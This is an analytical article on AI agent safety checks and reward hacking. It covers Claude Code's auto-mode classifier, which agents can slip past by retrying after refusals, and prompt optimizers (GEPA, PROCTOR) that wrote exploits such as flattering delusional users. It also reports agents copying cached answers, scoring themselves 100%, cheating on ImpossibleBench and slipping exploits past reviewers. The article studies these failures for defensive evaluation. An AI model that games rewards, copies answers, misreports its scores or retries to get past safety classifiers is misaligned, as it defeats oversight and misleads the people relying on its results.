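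The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the quick decision and to choose what the classifier sees, so they are not a held-out test. The true miss rate could therefore be somewhat higher than 17%.

### Three tries at a 17% miss rate

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. In the March design, the system stopped the agent and brought in the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If no user was available, the run ended.

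False alarms make it impractical to stop a run at the first refusal, though that would be simpler. At a rate of 0.4% per action, a run with 200 checked actions would have only a 45% chance of finishing without a false alarm. Most refusals may well be false alarms. If one checked action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), only about one refusal in six would be correct. Refusals aren't rare in practice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included at least one.

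The cost is that a dangerous action can get another chance. If an agent makes three dangerous attempts and the classifier misses each one independently with probability 0.17, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.17)³ ≈ 0.43.

This makes the classifier's approval weaker evidence that an action is safe. On a single try, a safe action is about 5.9 times as likely to get through as a dangerous one (99.6% against 17%). When both get up to three tries, the ratio falls to about 2.3. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from 52 cases. Its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the chance that a dangerous action gets through within three tries could be anywhere from about 26% to 65%.

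Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. The table shows how much this could matter, using invented figures that all assume an average miss rate of 17% on the first attempt.

| Assumption about the retries | Chance that a dangerous action gets through |
|---|---|
| The classifier always repeats its first verdict | 17% |
| After each refusal, the agent makes another dangerous attempt only half the time | 27% |
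| The miss rate is 65% in a fifth of situations and 5% in the rest | 31% |
| All three verdicts are independent | 43% |
| The miss rate rises to 25% and then 35% as the agent learns from the reasons | 60% |

There are good reasons to expect a figure below 43%. A misunderstanding about consent comes from what the user wrote, which doesn't change between tries, so the classifier will tend to give the same verdict again. If some situations are harder for it than others and the agent learns nothing between tries, the figure is always lower than it would be if the tries were independent. Many retries will also be safer than the first attempt. Anthropic reports that after a false alarm the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and it may often do the same after a correct refusal.

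Learning from the refusals has the opposite effect, even if the agent intends no harm. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiment weren't trying to break their programs when they changed them to satisfy a wrong test. Similarly, an agent that revises an action to address the stated reason for a refusal might fix what the classifier flagged and leave the real danger in place. Finding out which effect is larger would require the miss rate on second and third tries, but the published error rates are for single actions.

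The design has since changed. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, documentation from September 2026, states that the reason is now the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" in most sessions. The agent therefore finds out little more than that the classifier refused, which should give it less to learn from. Reaching either limit now pauses auto mode and brings back the permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

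Runs that can't prompt anyone no longer stop at the limit; the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing hours of work to a few false alarms, but it also lets an unattended run make more than three attempts. With ten independent attempts, the chance that the classifier misses at least one is 84%. The same reservations about independence apply even more strongly with so many attempts.

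### Why delegated work needs its own check

Claude Code can also act as an orchestrator and give parts of a task to subagents, each with its own conversation. In a subagent's conversation, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message. To a classifier that decides what is allowed by reading the user's messages, whatever the orchestrator asks for therefore looks as if the user had authorised it.

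Suppose a user asks Claude Code to tidy up some old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete every branch on the shared server that matches a pattern. A reader can tell from the original conversation that the user never asked for this, but in the subagent's conversation the orchestrator's instruction appears as the user's request.

The classifier checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while the user's own words are still available for comparison. It also checks the subagent's actions as they happen. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, because something it read, such as a web page with planted instructions, might have changed its behaviour.

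The last check can't block anything. If it finds a problem, the orchestrator still gets the subagent's results, with a security warning in front of them. This preserves useful work, but it leaves the response to the warning up to the orchestrator, which delegated the task to get those results.

The check before delegation seems to have been added later than the others. Anthropic described it in March, but according to the later documentation, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.178 didn't examine the instruction before the subagent started. Newer versions also check the messages agents send one another during a task.

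### The comparison with human approvers

Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. By late November, according to Anthropic, it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the main evidence for this decision. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

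The testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The result is better evidence about tired approvers than careful ones. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The commands were clearly dangerous, so they didn't test the classifier's known weakness, which is ambiguous consent. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. People do pay attention to some requests. In the newer figures, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work.

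A second comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the error rates for single actions, these figures include what happened after a refusal. But users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to the classifier.

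The best test of whether improvements to the classifier generalise came from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of synthetic attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the classifier on a second set that Anthropic never saw. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%.

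All of these tests concern whether an action is dangerous. Vorwerck also describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, who use auto mode to have agents work overnight on improving evaluation scores. The classifier can stop such an agent from damaging the company's systems, but it doesn't check whether a higher score means better driving.

### Refusals that reach the user

Users can also see which actions the classifier blocked. They can tell the agent to retry one, or they can change what the classifier allows. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that repeated refusals for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context, such as which servers belong to the user's company. Users can supply that context in ordinary sentences, which the classifier reads along with its rules.

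After several refusals, Claude Code offers to draft these sentences itself. It uses the project's files and settings, along with the names of the servers, storage locations and commands from the agent's recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit individual entries afterwards.

This should reduce false alarms, but it also lets the agent's past actions influence what the classifier later trusts. A person still has to approve the draft, and may well read it more carefully than one of many permission prompts. Some limits don't depend on that person's attention. The classifier ignores such settings if they are stored in the project's own files, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself exceptions. By default, neither a user's request nor an added exception can override the rule against sending private data outside. The other entries that the user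 accepts go into a personal settings file, which the classifier reads in every later session.

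## A prompt optimizer that writes the exploit down

A prompt optimizer repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. No one has to approve its changes, whereas a Claude Code user has to approve any draft that changes what the classifier trusts. If the scoring has a flaw, the optimizer may write an exploit into the instructions, where people can at least read it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether being able to read the exploit makes reward hacking easier to catch and remove.

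### How GEPA works

They used an optimizer called GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, had proposed it as a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning (RL). It involves two models. A working model does the task, and an optimizer model rewrites the working model's system prompt, the standing instructions that it reads before every task. Neither model's weights change. GEPA starts with a pool containing one simple prompt and repeats these steps:

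1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the working model with it on a small batch of training tasks (ten in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments).
2. Show the optimizer model the prompt, the tasks, the answers and the rewards, and ask it for a better prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and drop it unless the average reward goes up.
4. Score a surviving prompt on a separate validation set (here 50 tasks) and add it to the pool.

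When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

In the first step, GEPA finds the top-scoring prompts for each validation task, removes any that another prompt beats across the board, and samples from the rest (the *Pareto frontier*) in proportion to how many tasks they top. A prompt with a mediocre average stays in use if it is the only one that solves some kind of problem. On four tasks, Agrawal and colleagues found that this method improved scores by about 12 points, compared with about 6 when they always picked the prompt with the best average. It should also help exploits survive, since an exploit that works on only one kind of task can top the scores there.

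The working model never receives a reward. All the feedback goes to the optimizer model, and the search's discoveries can accumulate only in the prompt. But the prompt can describe the reward. One optimized prompt included the warning "Changing your answer results in a score of 0.0."

The optimizer model reads whole answers alongside their scores, and Agrawal and colleagues added compiler errors and lists of failed criteria where these were available. The validation set is more protected because GEPA uses its scores only to choose among prompts. But GEPA scores the validation tasks with the same reward, so an exploit works just as well on them.

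### Three rewards with a known flaw

Biddulph and Carroll built three environments that rewarded behavior they didn't want. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, as the working model, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 as the prompt optimizer.

In the first, the model answered multiple-choice exam questions, half of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hint might be a user's opinion, for instance, or code that appeared to check the answer. On those questions, the model earned its reward only by giving the hinted answer.

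The second environment simulated users who asked about delusional beliefs, such as that a car follows them everywhere. Notes from past conversations showed whether the user trusted AI blindly or checked its advice. For sceptical users, the reward depended on sensible criteria such as offering a more realistic explanation, but for trusting users it depended only on how fully the model agreed with them.

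In the third, the model linked two words through a chain of set phrases, as in ROCK → ROLL → DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then had to list every reason its links might be invalid. The judge that scored the chain also read this list, so the model could lose its reward by answering honestly.

To measure true reward, Biddulph and Carroll counted only correct exam answers, applied the sensible criteria to every user, and gave half the word-chain score for genuine self-criticism and half for the chain with all commentary removed. The hacking rate is the share of tasks with an available exploit on which the model used it. These are the results for the highest-scoring prompts:

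| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions (best prompt for each of six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Flattery of trusting users | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

A model that follows every hint gets half the questions wrong, so its true reward can't exceed 0.5. The best flattery prompt sorted users into "The Believer" and "The Skeptic". It forbade the working model from doubting a believer's idea and recommended citing quantum physics to support it.

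These are the best prompts, and most runs did worse. In five of the eight cases, including flattery and word chains, the optimizer also saw answers from a teacher, a copy of the working model that had already learned the task through RL. The word-chain runs that Biddulph and Carroll used to test removing the exploit had no teacher, and their average hacking rate was 47%.

### Finding the exploit in the prompt

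Biddulph and Carroll mainly compared optimized prompts with the written reasoning of models trained with RL on the same flawed rewards. For each answer in which a model hacked the reward, they asked a judge model whether the prompt, or the RL model's reasoning, stated the strategy. They call the share of hacks with a stated strategy the monitor's recall.

Among systems that hacked often, recall was higher for prompts than for the reasoning of RL models in all three environments. The gap was widest for word chains, where recall was 93% for prompts from runs that told the optimizer to look for exploits and 1% for RL reasoning. For flattery, the reasoning revealed the strategy in about 45% of hacks by the RL models that hacked most. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that this figure would have been about 75% if Claude Opus 5 had been the judge instead of GPT-5. The two judges disagreed on 18% of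 reasoning samples and 4% of prompts. Reasoning often drifts towards the rewarded answer without giving a motive, whereas a prompt usually contains a plain instruction.

The difference makes sense because the two methods store what they find in different places. If the working model wouldn't hack on its own, GEPA has to put something in the prompt to make it hack. RL can store the same habit in the weights, and the model can then act on it without mentioning it. But if the working model already hacks, the prompt needn't mention the exploit either. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't need to discourage this. An optimized prompt therefore shows only what the search added, so a developer still has to test the original model for exploits it already uses.

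A prompt can also contain an exploit that the model doesn't carry out. The judge flagged 30 of the 56 hinted-question prompts with a hacking rate of 20% or less. Most of these contained an instruction to repeat an answer from earlier in the conversation, but the user asked the model not to. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's request in one such case, the average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

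### Two choices that favoured the prompts

In three of the four versions of GEPA in the experiment, the optimizer model had instructions to include any strategy that raised the reward, even an unethical one, with the explanation that this would help expose flaws in the reward. The high recall could therefore be partly circular, since an optimizer instructed to write down exploits will probably do so.

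An appendix reports the runs without that instruction separately. On hinted questions, the instruction made almost no difference to recall. In each of the other two environments, only one of the nine runs without it produced prompts that hacked more than 60% of the time. The word-chain run's prompts had a recall of 32%, compared with 93% with the instruction and 1% for RL. One run is very little evidence, so we still mostly don't know how openly an ordinary optimizer describes the subtler exploits.

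The optimizers also seemed reluctant to suggest hacks unprompted, which Biddulph and Carroll attribute to the models' alignment training. This reluctance helps a developer who wants a safe prompt, because the model that receives the rewards may decline to exploit them, but it makes auditing a reward harder, because a prompt without hacks may only mean that the optimizer held back.

The other choice was to test hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning in writing. Biddulph and Carroll picked these deliberately because they expected prompts to reveal them better than reasoning would. They expect prompts and reasoning to be about equally revealing for complicated exploits, such as those in coding tasks, where a model usually has to work out the hack in writing. The results therefore support reading prompts to detect simple habits like flattery and overconfidence, which are common and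 hard to spot in reasoning, but they don't establish that prompts are generally easier to monitor.

### Deleting the offending lines

Once the exploit is written in the prompt, someone can delete it, which Biddulph and Carroll call *sanitization*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each optimized prompt and a description of the exploit, and asked it to remove whatever encouraged the exploit and keep the rest. On average, sanitization lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and reduced hacking. For word chains, the hacking rate fell from 47% to 25% and the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

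How much useful advice remains in a prompt depends on how much it had originally. One flattery prompt kept its guidance to respond kindly to a delusional belief while giving the real explanation, and that guidance now applied to everyone. A shortened prompt for hinted questions kept only an instruction about the format of the answer.

Sanitization also requires knowing what the task was for. When Gemini 3 Pro was given only a general definition of exploiting a flaw in the scoring, it did about as well as before on hinted questions and flattery, but it hardly helped on word chains, where the hacking rate fell only to 43%. It left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless unless you know that every user asks for a critique.

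Even the specific description covered only missing self-criticism and left out what looks like a second exploit, of a lenient judge. One sanitized word-chain prompt still told the model that ordinary pairs such as "the car" were acceptable and high-scoring, although the users had asked for set phrases whose meaning goes beyond the individual words. The measure of true reward probably wouldn't detect this exploit either, because the same judge scores the chain there.

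Some leftover lines had effects that are hard to predict from their wording. Describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. An instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID" led it to support delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice such lines and remove them.

That may be optimistic for prompts in general. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt kept the original instructions and added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A reader would find the trivia odd but would be unlikely to guess its effect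 without running the prompt.

Length is a smaller obstacle. The best prompts in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments ran from about 600 to 3,500 characters, so a person can read one in a few minutes. Biddulph and Carroll also had a model cut passages that didn't contribute to the reward. Prompts could shrink to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shortened prompts stated the exploit as often as the originals.

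### Which method finds more loopholes

In Biddulph and Carroll's environments, RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the working model as GEPA. Agrawal and colleagues also reported that GEPA scored higher than RL on five of six ordinary benchmarks, with an average of about 4,000 trial runs against RL's 24,000. But GEPA's search isn't necessarily thorough. In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three environments, no prompt matched the reward that RL reached, and on word chains GEPA improved significantly when it could imitate an RL-trained teacher.

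RL's advantage there could be due to its larger budget. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same budget and the same working model, also Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model wrote strategies for getting the best outcome under a set of regulations, and a simulator scored them. Thirty-two environments used real regulations, minus amendments that had closed known loopholes. In one, a traveller can save money by booking a connecting flight and getting off at the layover. Another 40 environments had planted loopholes, in realistic institutions or invented worlds. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and the search continued.

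The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many samples in one pass, no feedback | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of rules | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| EvoPrompt (a model combines and varies earlier candidates) | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| RL | 61% | 52% | 52% |

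RL found the most loopholes in real regulations, but it had no lead on planted ones. On real regulations it was barely ahead of EvoPrompt after the first strategy, at 44% to 43%, and the gap widened later. Liu and colleagues explain that a planted environment has little left to find after its main loophole, whereas in real regulations it helps to keep adapting the search as each loophole closes. With fixed weights, the search stays close to what the model would have written anyway. This explanation is plausible, though RL's lead over the next-best method amounts to finding every loophole in only two or three more of the 32 environments. The comparison also left out GEPA, which reads answers alongside their scores and might have done better than the other prompt optimizers.

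The methods may also find different loopholes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model with RL against judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket. If the model produces N answers per training step, uses an exploit in a fraction p of them, and the judge accepts the exploit with probability f, the exploit initially earns

N × p × f

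rewards per step. With 256 answers, an exploit that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% earns about 1.2. In all 12 of the main runs where hacking took hold, the model first adopted the exploit with the highest value of this product. In only six of them was it also the exploit that the judge accepted most often.

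RL therefore depends on what the model already does by accident. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the exploits through earlier fine-tuning, because the original model produced them in only 19 of about 175,000 answers. An optimizer model can instead infer from a few scored answers that a hint raises the score, and make a rare exploit routine by adding one sentence to the prompt. But it may never suggest a lone bracket.

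This matters for Biddulph and Carroll's proposal to run GEPA in an environment before RL, so that developers can patch the exploits that appear in the prompts. It should catch some exploits with little effort, but developers who screen environments by other means still find problems later. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi's developers first used agents to hunt for hacks, then kept auditing during training because the model might discover shortcuts the agents had missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on another model trained with RL, describes audits before training followed by 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, though some of these fixes were for broken tasks rather than exploits.

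### Whether readable search is safer

Moving the search into text mainly makes the search easier to inspect. The pressure towards a flawed reward is just as strong, and with encouragement GEPA found prompts that led the model to hack more than 90% of the time in every environment. Safety improves when someone reads the prompt and acts on what they find, and how much it improves depends on what happens after they reject a prompt.

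If the developer discards the rejected prompt and starts an independent run, the reader's approval stays informative, as the test did in MacDermott's example. If the optimizer instead gets the prompt back with the reader's objections, it can revise the prompt until the reader approves it, and the exploit may remain in a form the reader misses.

Biddulph and Carroll didn't test repeated rejection, but Liu and colleagues did something similar with RL. They extended training in five of their environments from 10 rounds to 100, adding rules against each exploit as it appeared. Later strategies often kept the same exploit but sounded more compliant with the new rules, as happened in the drug patent and credit card environments. A prompt optimizer that receives a reader's objections might also keep the exploit and change the wording.

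So far GEPA's prompts have been readable partly because nothing penalised the optimizer for stating an exploit. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a post about an earlier version of the work, Biddulph doesn't expect illegible prompts unless someone trains the optimizer to write them. Biddulph also suggests using RL to improve the optimizer. If that training gave less reward to prompts that failed a safety review, the optimizer could learn to write exploits that reviewers overlook. The review would then lose its value, as a monitor does when developers train against it.

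## A production system that rewrote prompts to please its judge

Biddulph and Carroll built flawed rewards on purpose, so they knew which exploits to look for in the prompts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of prompt optimization in production, where the flaws came as a surprise. The prompts were for language models that reviewed contracts, checked documents against company policy or rated code quality. Wahi, an AI research engineer, tested the prompts on ten suites of cases, nine of them legal or commercial. Another language model supplied much of the score.

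### False improvements

One early loop optimized a judge instead of an agent. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the loop kept whichever instructions brought the judge's ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. At one point the optimizer replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the evaluation program recorded each missing rating as a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop promoted the broken prompt.

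Average error did fall, because the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s were further from the reference ratings, on average, than a constant 3. Comparing the judge with a constant answer would have exposed this before optimization began, and treating a missing rating as an error would have ruled out the placeholder. Scoring software can also wrongly lower a score. When a different patch made an agent return its correct findings as a list, the scoring program crashed, which could give the agent a zero.

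In the policy suites, an agent had to decide whether a clause broke a rule, quote the offending words and explain the problem. A judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain stock terms, so the optimizer rewrote the prompt to make every explanation open with a passage full of them. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding violations. The starting figure was probably too low, because this kind of judge also rejected sound explanations that lacked a particular phrase. Even so, the new figure is a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning.

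In another case the error came from the labels, not the judge. A program that imported human reviews marked a clause as acceptable whenever a certain phrase was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comments described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, and the agent correctly said so. Because the label was wrong, this counted as a false alarm, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In a one-off evaluation, the wrong label would have lowered the agent's score by one mark, but in the loop it also left the agent without correct rules that it needed for later contracts.

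The largest score inflation came from agents that found the answers. In early runs they could read files, and their folders still held results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. On a suite of 47 contract cases, the agent copied these answers and scored 100%. Without file access and the old results, the same agent scored 68.1%, or 32 cases. Agents also scored exactly 100% on five other suites, where clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. The clean scores may slightly understate what the agents could do, because removing the tools caused other problems. In one baseline, some cases timed out because the prompt still told the agent to read a reference file.

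### Dividing the work

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, gives different powers to different models. An orchestrator holds all the tools. It runs the tests, stores the current prompt and applies changes to it. A critic reads the training cases the agent failed and explains what went wrong, but may not suggest wording. An optimizer turns the explanation into a small patch for the prompt. It never sees the test harness and can't apply its own patch. A teacher then grades the patch on whether it generalises, fits the rest of the prompt, is concise, and gives instructions the agent could follow.

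A patch has to pass a set of mechanical checks and then the teacher. If it does, the orchestrator applies it, reruns the training cases, and keeps it only if

R(S + p) ≥ R(S),

where S is the current prompt, p is the patch and R is the share of training cases passed.

This division prevents the optimizer from approving its own work, but doesn't shield it from the verdicts. The critic sees which training cases failed and passes on a diagnosis, so the optimizer still works towards a higher score, though it has fewer ways to get one.

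*AEVAL*, a report from NVIDIA (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports separating the agent that does a task from the one that grades it. It describes an agent that was testing a *skill*, a package of instructions and code that teaches an agent a task. The skill failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent repaired it, ran it again and gave it a score of 100%, using criteria it had written after seeing the corrected output. In the replacement system, one agent writes the criteria before the run and a separate agent grades the result. A criterion met only because of a repair counts as failed. The evidence is a handful of cases. The failure doesn't depend on a leaked answer or an easily fooled judge, so cleaning up the folders would not have prevented it.

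### What each safeguard cuts off

PROCTOR's critic, optimizer and teacher have no tools, so they can't look for cached answers. They start each iteration with only the text that the orchestrator gives them, so information about what the judge scores highly can carry over only through the prompt or the orchestrator's scorecard, where a person can read it. The agent under test runs in a sandbox without file access.

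The mechanical checks are fixed rules that reject a patch if it adds more than one example, edits more than two instructions (five if the critic has asked for a restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the output format. The teacher can't overrule a rejection, however persuasive the patch is. The checks also run first, so a patch that fails them never reaches the teacher.

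Such rules catch only the problems someone anticipated. The scan for tool instructions looks for known phrasings and would miss an unfamiliar one. The patch that filled explanations with stock terms could probably have passed every check, since it didn't need tools, examples or a change of format.

The limits on edits are meant to slow memorisation, but over a typical run of five iterations a prompt could still gain five examples and ten edited instructions, and most of the suites have fewer than twenty cases. Wahi therefore also requires each example to be anonymous, newly written and built around a stated principle, and the teacher checks for passages of about ten words copied from a training case. In the later framework paper, Wahi points out that a single edit can replace a large block of text, and that limiting the text doesn't limit the change in behaviour. In the timed-out cases, for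 example, an instruction not to call missing tools fixed two of four when it stood below the original instruction to read a file. Nearly the same instruction, placed above the original and marked as taking priority, fixed all four.

The orchestrator splits each suite once at the start and holds out about a fifth of the cases, which the other models never see. After each iteration, it records only the overall pass rate on these cases and never reads the individual failures. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, it logs an overfitting warning. The held-out score doesn't affect which patches are kept, so the loop can't optimize it directly within a run, but developers who use it to compare many runs would gradually make it less reliable.

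Most of the suites are too small for this to work. Wahi skips the held-out set when a suite has fewer than twenty cases, as seven of the ten do. In the other three, apart from the largest, the held-out set has four to eight cases. Suppose a sound patch fixes one failing case in ten, and an eight-case held-out set includes three failures. The patch has a 73% chance (0.9³) of fixing none of them, in which case the system would wrongly warn of overfitting.

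### Cases that no honest system can pass

The last safeguard came from a mistake in one of the 47 contract cases, where the expected answer was to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so the copying was exposed when the agents that scored 100% turned out to have given it. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and calls them *canaries*. A perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone relies on the result.

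A canary can reveal a leak that nobody anticipated, because its answer could hardly have come from anywhere but the leak. Canaries are less reliable if the agent copies only some of the answers. If the agent copies 30% of them at random, one canary has a 30% chance of catching it, and a set of five has an 83% chance. Such an agent would rarely get a perfect score, so the developer has to check its answers to the canaries directly.

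Placing a canary is also a problem. If it is among the training cases, the critic sees a failure to fix, and a patch that taught the agent to report full stops would pass it without any leak. If it is in the held-out set, the orchestrator couldn't detect a pass unless the whole set was perfect, because it reads only the total. A separate set of canaries that never counts towards the score or reaches the critic would avoid both problems. Wahi's framework paper does recommend reporting canaries separately from accuracy, and treats a pass as a reason to investigate, since an ambiguous case or a scoring bug could also cause one.

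*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat on coding benchmarks. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the written task and told the models to follow the task, so a model could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one version based on real software issues. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, though the models also did worse on the ordinary tasks. This supports Wahi's decision to put the answers out of the agents' reach instead of telling them not to look.

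Zhong and colleagues also found that letting models resubmit after learning which tests had failed raised their average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. When models could instead stop and ask for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

### Thirteen interventions

Over about fifty iterations, Wahi counted thirteen occasions on which PROCTOR's automatic safeguards rejected or reversed a change.

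| Reason | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Training pass rate fell | 6 | The teacher had approved all six patches |
| Patch told the agent to use tools | 3 | For example, to read files or run commands |
| Too many new examples | 2 | The optimizer's own instructions allowed three, but the check allowed one |
| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 | The early failure described above |
| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 | It had copied a cached answer |

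Some of these are weak evidence for the safeguards. The placeholder doesn't seem to belong in the list because, according to another part of the report, the automatic gate promoted that prompt and only a human audit caught it. The two patches with too many examples broke a rule that nobody had given the optimizer. Rejecting them did little harm, but it shows how two versions of the same rule can become inconsistent when stored in different files.

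The six reversals, in which the teacher approved a patch that lowered the measured score, are the most informative results. They made up about one iteration in eight. The teacher reads each patch without seeing its effect. In the worst reversal, a suite fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. These percentages fit the smallest suite, where they would mean a fall from eight passes out of nine to three. That drop is too large to attribute to noise, because rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case.

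A study of judges as gates suggests when to expect such errors. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, assume that a judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself and compare. If the judge's own answer is right with probability c, and there are k possible answers, its ROC-AUC is at most

½ [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)],

provided that the judge and the model it grades don't avoid sharing mistakes. A judge that only guesses (c = 1/k) gets 0.5. On research mathematics with five options, a judge that solved 27% of the problems could reach 0.54 at best, and in fact scored 0.49.

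The researchers then let judges decide which edits to an agent's instructions to keep. Two judges that had failed a preliminary test of this ability accepted 33% and 50% of the harmful edits. A judge that had passed accepted no harmful edits but rejected 44% of the helpful ones. These rates are rough because each condition had only two or three runs. PROCTOR's teacher arguably has a harder job than these judges, because it has to predict a patch's effect from the text alone, while the judges scored answers.

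### The judge keeps the last word

Wahi argues for demoting the judge "from oracle to advisor". PROCTOR demotes the teacher, whose approval is never enough by itself, but not the judge that grades the agent's work. The pass rate decides whether a patch stays, and this judge determines part of that rate in the policy suites and all of it in the two suites where agents write freely about contracts.

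Two of the false improvements above would therefore have passed the rerun. Filling explanations with stock terms raised the pass rate, and so did deleting the tax rules when the label was wrong. A held-out set with the same judge or the same faulty labels could have shown the same gains. *The Blind Curator* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that discard bad skills based on observed failures. If a biased judge misses those failures, the agents silently stop discarding the skills.

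The rule also depends only on the total. A patch that fixes five cases and breaks five others leaves R unchanged, so the rule keeps it. The critic receives the broken cases in the next iteration, but only as ordinary failures, because PROCTOR checks what a patch broke only when the total falls. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this hidden damage under a slightly stricter rule, which kept an edit to an agent's instructions only if the overall validation score rose. Across five benchmarks and four models, the accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the items that the agent had previously solved.

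Their alternative compares the old and new instructions on each item and accepts an edit only if the newly solved items outnumber the newly broken ones by more than luck would plausibly explain. Final scores rose by 8.7 points on average. But this method would be hard to use on most of Wahi's suites. At the conventional 5% level, an edit needs at least five newly solved cases and no broken ones. An agent that passes 12 of 17 cases has only five left to solve, so the method would reject any edit that didn't bring it to 17. With so few cases, a looser test would accept more edits that scored better by luck.

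### An optimizer that remembers the objections

PROCTOR's helpers start fresh in each iteration, but the optimizer keeps its memory within an iteration. When the teacher rejects a patch, the optimizer receives the objections and can revise it, for up to three attempts in total. Wahi concedes that a patch accepted on the third attempt may be an improvement or may only be better at satisfying the teacher.

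If the teacher objects that a new limit on contract length seems to come from particular test cases, the optimizer can keep the limit and present it as general policy. According to the report, a limit taken from a professional standard and one guessed from three failing cases may have the same wording. The teacher has to judge the rule's origin from only the optimizer's text and the failed cases. The optimizer can use a written objection to decide what to change in that text, so its retries become a directed search.

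Rerunning the training cases doesn't solve this, because a patch that memorises them will do well. A held-out set might, but seven suites don't have one. In those suites, the main defence against memorisation is the teacher, which the optimizer can repeatedly test patches against.

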